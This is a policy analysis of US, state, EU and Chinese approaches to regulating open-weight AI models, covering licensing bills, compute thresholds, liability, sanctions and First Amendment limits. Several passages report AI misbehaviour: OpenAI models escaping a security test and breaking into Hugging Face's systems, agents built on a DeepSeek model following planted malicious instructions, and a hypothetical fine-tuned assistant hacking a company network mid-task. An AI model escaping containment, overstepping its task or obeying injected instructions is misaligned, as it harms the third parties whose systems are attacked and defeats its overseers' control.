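If American open models have to wait for review and Chinese ones do not, some developers will build on whichever new model they can get. Refusing a release would be worse than delaying it, because a Chinese laboratory might publish an equally capable model a few months after the US government blocked a dangerous American one. MacCarthy proposes making testing a condition of access to the American market for all models, including Chinese ones, which he thinks would also strengthen the US position in safety talks with Beijing. But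 this would mean restricting models that have already been published, which is much harder to enforce than a review of new ones.

Much of this dispute would disappear if the government relied on its capability threshold. An open model below the NSA's threshold is not a covered frontier model, so its developer needs no exemption. The exemption matters only for open models above the threshold, where an irrevocable release is most dangerous. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August that open models did not yet match the best American ones. The exemption may therefore have done little harm so far, but it will be harder to defend as open models improve.

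### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would write review into law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, who released its text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

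All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer get permission before release? | No, but the government could block a dangerous model | Yes, for advanced models | The model must meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block it |
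| Who tests the model? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want what Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The commerce secretary would get this power almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. During that time, the government could halt a model before writing the standards the model was supposed to meet.

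Whether the SAFE AI Act would end open release, as critics say, depends largely on those standards. Many open models could meet a limit on what a model can do, such as how much it can help someone build a biological weapon, but none could meet a requirement that the developer monitor users or withdraw the model on demand.

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a proposal of the second kind, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model can do this only to copies on its own servers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, avoided this problem by limiting its shutdown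 requirement to copies under the developer's control. Without a similar limit, a kill-switch law would effectively ban developers from publishing the weights of the most powerful models.

### Which open models a threshold would cover

A compute threshold can exempt most open models without mentioning them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and placed heavier duties on larger developers, as Restrepo (2026) explains in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per word fragment for each weight the model uses to process that fragment. Consider a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time and trains on 30 trillion fragments:

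6 × (1 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is less than a fifth of the threshold, even though the model would be large. Many of the biggest open models use only a small share of their weights for each fragment of text, so a model with over a trillion weights could also fall below the threshold. Later training by trial and error adds to the total, sometimes by a lot.

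The July bill also used a narrower concept of marginal risk than the NTIA did. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), left out information already public in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model such as Claude or Qwen). A developer could point to a textbook that already contained the dangerous information, but not to a Chinese model that did. This prevents each developer from excusing its release by citing the previous one, but an American laboratory might have to treat a risk as catastrophic even if its own decision hardly affects it.

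### Liability for modified versions

The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model, a hobbyist fine-tunes it into an office assistant, and the assistant breaks into a company's network while trying to finish a routine task. The company could argue that the laboratory is liable because it built the system that did the damage, and the laboratory would reply that fine-tuning had made it the hobbyist's model.

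A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball would favour the laboratory by treating anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the fine-tuned version. That is fair to the laboratory if a hobbyist's fine-tuning caused the problem, but the fault might have been in the original model, and a hobbyist is unlikely to be able to pay for the damage. SB 1047 would have treated someone who fine-tuned a covered model as a new developer only if they spent at least $10 million on the fine-tuning.

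Liability to third parties is a bigger problem for open-weight developers than liability to users. The Apache and MIT licences disclaim responsibility for what the software does, but a disclaimer binds only people who accept the licence, and a company whose network is damaged by someone else's use of a model never accepted it. Unlike a hosted provider, the publisher of open weights would, if held liable, be responsible for harm caused by an unknown number of strangers whose changes to the model it cannot see.

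The word "unintended" limits this somewhat. If the hobbyist had removed the safeguards to attack the company, the hobbyist, at least, would have intended the attack, and the laboratory would have a stronger defence. The June executive order directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### State and European law

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In September, Senate negotiators had considered overriding them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Open-weight developers may therefore have to follow state rules whether or not Congress passes one of the bills.

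The main state laws so far are about disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Their developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law applies to both open and hosted models and does not require state approval for a release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had this ban removed.

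Both states consider a developer's revenue only when deciding whether it is "large", but a federal draft from June 2026 did not cover any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Under that draft, a non-profit laboratory with little revenue could have published a very powerful model without any of these duties.

The EU AI Act explicitly exempts all but the most powerful open models from some documentation requirements. Developers of general-purpose models must normally give technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model. An open-source developer need not do this if it publishes the weights and architecture under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

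The exemption from documentation does not apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The hypothetical model above would exceed this threshold but fall far below California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train.

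The EU does not require approval before release either. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall could not remove copies already downloaded. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, which hardly any hobbyist could afford.

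### China's control over its laboratories

China regulates AI services more strictly than it regulates weights. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, and many of these services must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A laboratory that only publishes weights does not offer such a service.

The Chinese government can still stop a release, "whether through legal or other means" (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). One legal route would be to add model weights to its list of technologies that companies need permission to export. It added recommendation algorithms to that list in 2020, while Trump was trying to force a sale of TikTok, which gave it a say in any deal.

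Press reports in July 2026 suggested that the Chinese government was considering export limits on open weights. That month President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". Many people took this as an endorsement of open weights, but Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

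For now China has good reasons to allow open releases, which help Chinese start-ups attract investors and staff, bring customers to Chinese cloud companies and undercut expensive American models. Open releases also suit laboratories that are short of chips, since others supply the hardware to run the models.

Webster infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptable risks, because they could have stopped the releases and did not. This is plausible, but it assumes that officials looked closely at each model before its release. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a growing cyber threat to China itself might. An American and British analysis in July rated the hacking abilities of top Chinese models as well behind the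 frontier, so this threat may still be some way off.

The argument that American review would leave open-weight AI to China depends on Beijing continuing to allow Chinese developers to release open-weight models. If Beijing stopped these releases, American developers could wait for review without losing users to new Chinese models, though the existing ones would remain available.

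## Restrictions on models that are already public

Once a model's weights are public, a government can act only on the developer, the sites that host the files, the cloud companies that run the model, and the users. The US government came closest to trying this in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3, which has about 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Within a day K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models.

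A few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of building "a sophisticated internal platform" to distil American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The administration was also reportedly considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Moonshot still published the weights on 27 July.

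Some American experts doubted that distillation explained K3's performance. One was Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which has good reason to complain about copying. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, thought people overstated the effect of distillation and that it was becoming less important as training methods changed. Moonshot also had little time to distill Fable 5, which was available for three days in June and then for about two weeks before the K3 announcement, though it could have distilled older models for much longer. Kratsios may well be right that Moonshot copied on a large scale, even if most of K3's ability came from Moonshot's own work.

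Distillation usually breaks the provider's terms of service, but it may not be theft. American copyright law requires a human author, so a model's answers probably have no copyright, and a company that sells those answers to the public would struggle to argue that they are secret. Secrecy matters because the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, provides for sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets. The government could argue that covert querying on an industrial scale extracts something secret about how the model works, even though each answer is harmless on its own.

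By early December the administration had apparently neither listed nor sanctioned Moonshot, and had not issued the hosting order. Industry opposition was one likely reason. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had signed the open letter against broad restrictions.

Relations with Beijing were probably another. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved those listings but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with China. Trump received President Xi at the White House in September. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that export controls and listings now bothered its Chinese contacts more than tariffs did, and that removal from the list was the goodwill gesture they most often requested. The threat of a listing may therefore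 be more useful to Washington in negotiations than the listing itself.

### The developer

In November, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, added seven companies to the Entity List. They included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS acted because it was worried that the companies would divert advanced chips, not because Alibaba publishes its Qwen models. Each entry requires a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", with a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

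An Entity List entry restricts what people send to the listed company. A download goes in the other direction, so listing Moonshot would not by itself make it illegal to download K3. If Hugging Face sent the file from an American server to a user in Brazil, that would be an export, but the exclusion for published material would cover it. An American engineer who found a way to run K3 faster could post the code publicly, though emailing it privately to Moonshot might require a licence.

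BIS has already listed one major open-weight developer, adding Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) in January 2025. Zhipu has since raised billions of dollars by selling shares and published GLM-5.2, which American companies can lawfully download and use.

A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American equipment and software for its next model. But Chinese companies already need a licence for the most important item, advanced chips, even when they buy through foreign subsidiaries, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Moonshot could also buy ordinary equipment through an unlisted affiliate, since BIS has suspended a rule that would extend listings to majority-owned affiliates. Chinese chips are becoming a more practical alternative. Sharma notes that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model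 running on their hardware the day it came out.

Sanctions would do more damage to Moonshot's business. If the Treasury put the company on its main sanctions list, Americans could not pay for its hosted service, and foreign banks would hesitate to process its dollar payments. This would threaten Moonshot's revenue from selling access to its models, which has reportedly tripled since K3's release.

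Sanctions would have less effect on the published weights. The exemption for informational materials might protect downloads, and the Treasury has already had trouble applying sanctions to public code. In August 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The code-sharing site GitHub removed the program's code, then restored it after the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy and republish it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the parts of the program that ran automatically and that nobody could alter, because they were not anyone's property. Moonshot has a better claim to own K3, since it sets licence terms for the model, but a person who copies the weights from another user has no dealings with Moonshot.

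### The hosting site

Hugging Face is an American company, so the U.S. government can reach it more easily than it can reach Moonshot. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary, a category that includes China. The department could try to use this power to stop American sites from distributing K3, though it rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and so has the same exemption for informational materials. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, therefore go a little too far when they write of "the absence of any U.S. legal tools for regulating published weights".

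The department used this power in June 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It banned new sales in the United States from July and updates from the end of September. Antivirus software soon becomes of little use without updates, so the ban affected existing customers too. A model's weights need no updates, so people who already have K3 could keep using it after a similar ban.

Copyright takedown notices are another option, but only the copyright owner can send them. Anthropic and OpenAI do not own K3, even if Moonshot trained it partly on their models' answers. Takedowns have also worked poorly on weights. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent notices to sites spreading it, but people kept sharing the files through BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another.

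The model's size does little to prevent this kind of sharing. At four bits per weight, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in a little over three hours. Users could also download the model from ModelScope in China, or find adapted copies that uploaders had renamed. A ban on hosting would mainly reduce casual use, and some people who went elsewhere would end up with tampered copies.

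### The cloud provider

Most users of a model as large as K3 pay a company to run it, so these companies are a better target for restrictions than the hosting site. If an order made them liable for running Chinese models, the large American cloud providers would probably drop K3 within days, because their lawyers would not want to take the risk.

K3's licence could give sanctions the same effect. According to Sharma, it requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Sanctions would forbid American cloud companies from making or continuing such an agreement, so a large one could not offer K3 without breaking either the sanctions or the licence. Smaller companies that don't need an agreement might be able to keep offering it. Moonshot presumably wrote the clause to earn money from large hosts, but the clause also gives the US government leverage over a model whose weights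 are public.

Customers could avoid these restrictions by renting machines and installing K3 themselves. It needs about two dozen H100s, which would cost about $72 an hour at $3 per chip. That is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a company or a well-funded criminal group. The government could require clouds to check what their customers run, but this would mean inspecting a lot of private computing to find one model, and customers could then move to clouds abroad.

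### The user

Congress has so far restricted users mainly through the government's own purchasing, as with the bans on DeepSeek in federal systems. According to Sharma, this is because a true ban on downloads "may not even be lawful".

Senator Josh Hawley proposed something close to such a ban in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek became popular. His Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China. Critics pointed out that a person who downloaded DeepSeek could face up to 20 years in prison. Congress has not passed the bill.

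Enforcement against individuals would be slow and unpopular. Investigators could demand download records from Hugging Face, but they could not tell from these who had received a copy from a friend or who still had one. When the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's software, it told existing users that they would face no penalties for keeping it.

### A general ban and partial enforcement

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology. The first two questions are linked because the easier a ban is to enforce, the less it covers. The government could easily stop American developers from publishing, but this would not affect the Chinese models that worry officials most. With more effort, it could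 remove Chinese models from large American sites and clouds, but adapted versions would cause repeated disputes about what counts as Chinese. It could hardly enforce a ban on possession.

Few companies openly support a general ban. Anthropic also opposes one, although it did not sign the industry letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts this, arguing that the company wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Uren cites a source close to the administration who told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

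The realistic option is therefore partial enforcement, and its value depends on what the government wants to achieve.

| Aim | Likely effect of removing a model from large American sites and clouds |
|---|---|
| Reduce the developer's income | Moderate, because customers in other countries can still pay |
| Keep American businesses from relying on the model | Large, because most companies obey the law and want technical support |
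| Protect businesses from hidden flaws | Moderate, because some would still use adaptations without knowing their origin |
| Stop deliberate misuse | Small, because a determined user can find a copy and rent machines |

Removal might make some misuse harder to detect. An American cloud company can keep records and must answer a subpoena, while a service in another country may do neither. But some would-be criminals lack the skill to install a large model and would give up if no ready-made service were available. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

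### Theft, security and dependence

The argument from theft is that if Chinese companies can copy American models cheaply and give the results away, investors will have less reason to fund the next American model. This is a good reason to punish a company that secretly distils models, but a weaker reason to take K3 away from users who had no part in the copying. American laboratories could reduce the problem themselves by detecting accounts that send suspiciously many prompts.

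Security is a better reason to restrict use. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. Newer Chinese models may do better, but a bank would want to check before giving one access to customers' accounts. This risk supports testing and rules for sensitive uses more than a general ban, because American models can have the same weakness.

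Public models also help attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, as Hedlin notes. But a restriction on American companies would do little to stop attackers, because they are the most willing to ignore it.

People who worry about dependence on China often point to Huawei, whose equipment many rural American networks installed because it was cheap. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from these networks. The approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, so Congress provided another $3 billion. After six years, the work is still unfinished. In 2026 seven senators cited this programme when they urged the Commerce Department to examine Chinese AI models.

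Sharma considers the comparison misleading for the weights themselves, because a user can keep them forever and nobody can remove them the way they would remove a radio. Replacing a model is also much cheaper than replacing thousands of radio masts. But the cost will rise as companies build more software around one family of models and their engineers learn its peculiarities. A government that wants to prevent dependence would have to act while switching is still easy, when the evidence of harm is weakest.

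The main argument against restrictions is that many people have good reasons to use Chinese models. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to another company. A ban on Chinese models would have slowed this investigation.

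*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance told lawmakers in December that open-weight models lower the cost of AI across many industries. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban to the steep American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices, and predicts that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and provoke retaliation. Researchers would also lose models they can take apart and modify, including for safety work.

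The case for a general ban is weak because it would mostly burden law-abiding users and do little to stop the rest. Restrictions on particular uses, such as in power grids or hospitals, are easier to defend because the operators are known, a flaw could cause serious harm, and officials can check compliance.

### Other countries' control over their AI

The June order against Fable and Mythos gave foreign governments a reason to prefer models they could run themselves. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to favour Chinese open-weight models over American frontier ones "at least on the margin". Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the order damaged the administration's campaign to export American AI.

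Chinese open models also carry a political risk. In October Beijing announced draft export controls, which Vivek Chilukuri describes in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a potential shift in its longtime embrace of open weights. A column in Singapore's Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing was not cutting off the supply but was making clear that it could. Such controls would not disable models that people had already downloaded, but they would leave foreign start-ups and research institutes with ageing models. Sharma therefore thinks that countries depend more on the next release than on the weights they have.

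A country also needs hardware to run the weights. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Many African projects that aim at sovereignty rely on American cloud providers. If Washington ordered those providers to stop running Chinese models, a Kenyan ministry could lose its service over a dispute that didn't involve Kenya. The ministry could keep the weights, but it would need somewhere else to run them.

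A country can protect itself to some extent by storing copies of the models it uses, owning some hardware and avoiding reliance on one supplier. Southeast Asia's main regional models already build on both American and Chinese ones. A more ambitious idea is a "third stack", a set of open models and varied hardware that would give middle-sized powers an alternative to the American and Chinese systems. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, this is viable only if a coalition of such countries agrees on common standards and pools its purchasing power. Until then, most of these countries will depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing, even if they run every model themselves.

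### Promoting American open models

Congress has also considered competing with Chinese models instead of restricting them. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The warnings could persuade cautious companies to switch without forcing them to, although foreign buyers may discount warnings from a government that is promoting its own country's products.

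Other proposals address the reasons American companies hold back from releasing open models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls for a safe harbour, a rule that protects developers from legal liability, usually if they meet certain conditions. This could matter to a company that would otherwise keep its weights private for fear of being sued over what strangers do with them. Sharma emphasises affordable computing power and finance more, because a free model is little use to a government that cannot afford to run it. She complains that American laboratories treat open models as a side project and that Washington has mostly not put its export programmes into practice.

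These measures would be hard to combine with limits on American releases. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that such limits probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models, which already accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year. More American open models would reduce dependence on China but would not reduce misuse, because an American model is just as hard to recall as a Chinese one.

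## Free speech limits on controlling or compelling the release of weights

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. If publishing weights is speech, the government needs a much stronger reason to stop it than if weights are an ordinary product. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it is speech. Judge Lin did not need to decide this to rule for Anthropic, because the speech in that case was the company's public criticism of the government. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when Americans needed a licence to put encryption software on the internet.

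### The encryption cases

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition because foreign targets could use it to hide from American intelligence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it, along with a program of under four printed pages and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. It dropped that requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

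In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that source code can also control a computer. Fletcher answered that computers would soon obey spoken commands too, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech.

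The ruling is of limited help to open-weight developers. Fletcher expressed no opinion on object code, the form that a computer runs, and weights resemble object code more closely than source code. She also relied on testimony, unrebutted by the government, that cryptographers communicate through source code. Judge Myron Bright, whose vote gave her the majority, found merit in the dissent, according to the legal reference site Internet Library. The Ninth Circuit then vacated the decision, so it is not a binding precedent, as the technology-policy mailing list Politech (2000) pointed out. A larger panel was due to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first.

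Philip Karn, an engineer, had less success in court. In 1994 the State Department told him that he could export a cryptography textbook containing printed source code, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech but upheld the restriction because the government was concerned about what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. An appeals court sent the case back after the Commerce Department took over the rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

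Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, received a similar answer about a program he wanted to post on his website. The government said he could publish it in a textbook but needed a licence to export it electronically, according to the journalism magazine AJR. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, finding that people export encryption software overwhelmingly for its function. In April 2000 a unanimous Sixth Circuit panel reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. Chief Judge Martin, who wrote the opinion, compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. The panel left open whether national security might outweigh that protection, and returned the case to the trial court because the government had just loosened its export rules.

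*Junger* still stands, but it concerned code that a person had written for other people to read. A 2001 New York case concerned something closer to weights. Film studios sued the magazine *2600* for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The appeals court accepted that even object code can be speech, but it upheld an order to take the program down because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock discs.

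### 3D-printed guns

The State Department removed Defense Distributed's gun files from the internet in 2013, and the Texas company sued in 2015. *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020) recounts the dispute. In December 2014, the company's founder, Cody Wilson, had emailed Blackman, a law professor who had already written about whether the government could prohibit people from sharing such files.

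A trial judge refused to let the company publish while the case continued, and an appeals court upheld the refusal 2–1 in 2016. The majority compared what each side would lose during the wait, without deciding whether the files were speech. The company could still publish later if it won, but if it published first and then lost, the files would stay online essentially forever. The dissenting judge thought the majority had tolerated a plain prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication.

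The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication. Several states then sued to stop it, and the government later wrote an exception for gun files into its export rules. The company's suit against the State Department therefore never produced a ruling on whether the files were speech.

A judge who followed the reasoning of the 2016 decision would deny a developer's request for a quick order allowing the release of finished weights, and would keep the weights private until the case was over.

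### Are weights speech?

Researchers publish weights so that others can test their results, and they learn a good deal by examining weights directly. Developers also make choices that look editorial. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that the First Amendment covers a company's choice of training data, its aims for a model's behaviour and its limits on the model's answers. An article in Lawfare goes further and calls language models "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity.

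Developers sometimes make a political point by releasing a model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 fine-tuned to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Bernstein was also making a political point when he built Snuffle around a hash function, a common kind of mathematical scrambling. The State Department controlled encryption programs but not hash functions, and he wanted to show that the distinction was absurd.

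Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Engineers do not choose the individual numbers in a weights file, and they could not read a page of them and say what they meant. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, so a law can restrict them because of what they do.

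The fact that researchers study weights does not show that weights are speech, since biologists study bacteria and bacteria are not speech. But weights can be expressive, as in a release like R1 1776, where the changes to the model convey a message.

Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is a separate question. Salib, a law professor, argues that the answers are not the speech of any protected speaker, so they get only the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speech, such as loudspeakers. The Supreme Court has hardly addressed the subject. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, noticed that almost every justice in a 2024 social-media case seemed to doubt that using AI tools, at least to sort posts, counts as protected speech. He concluded that the First Amendment might not stop onerous AI regulation in practice.

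A judge could avoid deciding whether the First Amendment protects weights by following the judge in Karn's case, who assumed some protection and asked whether the government had a good enough reason for the restriction. The paper that describes a model and the source code that trained it have a stronger claim to protection, because both fit the reasoning in *Junger*.

### Levels of scrutiny

Courts require the government to justify some restrictions more strongly than others. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, is the default for rules based on the content of speech. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to rules, such as noise limits, that burden speech for reasons other than its content. If a rule does not affect speech at all, courts will accept almost any sensible reason for it.

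Consider a law that forbids publishing the weights of any model that fails an official test for help with biological weapons.

| Level | When a court would use it | What the government must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Weights are not speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim | The law survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law targets what weights do | An important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and no much greater burden on speech than the aim requires | The law probably survives if the test is sound |
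| Strict scrutiny | The law targets what a model says | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule | Uncertain, because a challenger would propose milder measures |

The hard part is choosing between the last two rows. A challenger would argue that the law targets information, since the model does its harm by explaining something. The government would argue that the law targets a capability. That argument would be easier to make about a model that breaks into computers on its own, because hacking is an act whether a person or a model does it. A threshold based on training compute is even more neutral, but it would also catch harmless models, so it is harder to defend as a close fit.

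A law against publishing models that criticise the president would fail both intermediate and strict scrutiny. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### An order not to publish

If weights are speech, an order blocking their release would be a prior restraint, which American courts presume is unconstitutional. The government can overcome that presumption on national security grounds, but doing so is difficult. When the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that to justify a restraint, publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The harm from an open model depends on how other people later use it,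 so the government would struggle to prove that the damage would be certain and immediate.

In 1979 one judge did find the danger great enough to bar *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The release of a comparable Chinese model could undermine an order blocking the release of an American one in the same way.

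Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, doubts that free speech doctrine would restrain the government in an emergency. In *The Once and Future Fable 5* (2026), he expects officials to work around, override or ignore court rulings on AI that they find sufficiently unacceptable.

The government can also defend a prior restraint by limiting officials' discretion and providing a fair procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court required that any restraint last only a short, fixed period, that a court review it promptly, and that the censor go to court and prove its case there. The encryption rules failed this test. Officials had 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court. Fletcher also objected to the standard, which let officials refuse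 any export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests.

An is-informed letter has much the same defects. The Commerce Department can send one without warning, an end date or a judge's approval. If publishing weights is speech, a letter that stopped a release would be hard to defend.

But in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago did not need the *Freedman* procedures for its park permits, because the city applied the same rules to every large event regardless of its message. The government would argue that a licence based on a model's hacking ability is just as neutral and so doesn't need them either. But park permits regulate where and when people may speak, whereas refusing a licence would keep the weights from the public altogether.

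### A licensing law with speech protections

Vagle argues that any regime for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This approach makes sense for a government as well as for developers. If Congress passed one of the licensing bills without such protections and a court later decided that weights were speech, the whole system could be struck down at once.

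A careful law modelled on *Freedman* would define the dangerous capability and the test for it, so that an official could not refuse a licence out of dislike for the developer. The agency might have 30 days to decide. To block the release, it would have to take its evidence to a judge, who would rule within a few more weeks.

Secret tests like the NSA's would make this harder, because the judge would have to examine classified evidence, perhaps with the help of a lawyer for the developer who has a security clearance. If understaffed testers missed the deadline and the law then allowed publication, a dangerous model could become permanently public. Letting a judge grant a short extension would reduce that risk without giving the agency an open-ended veto.

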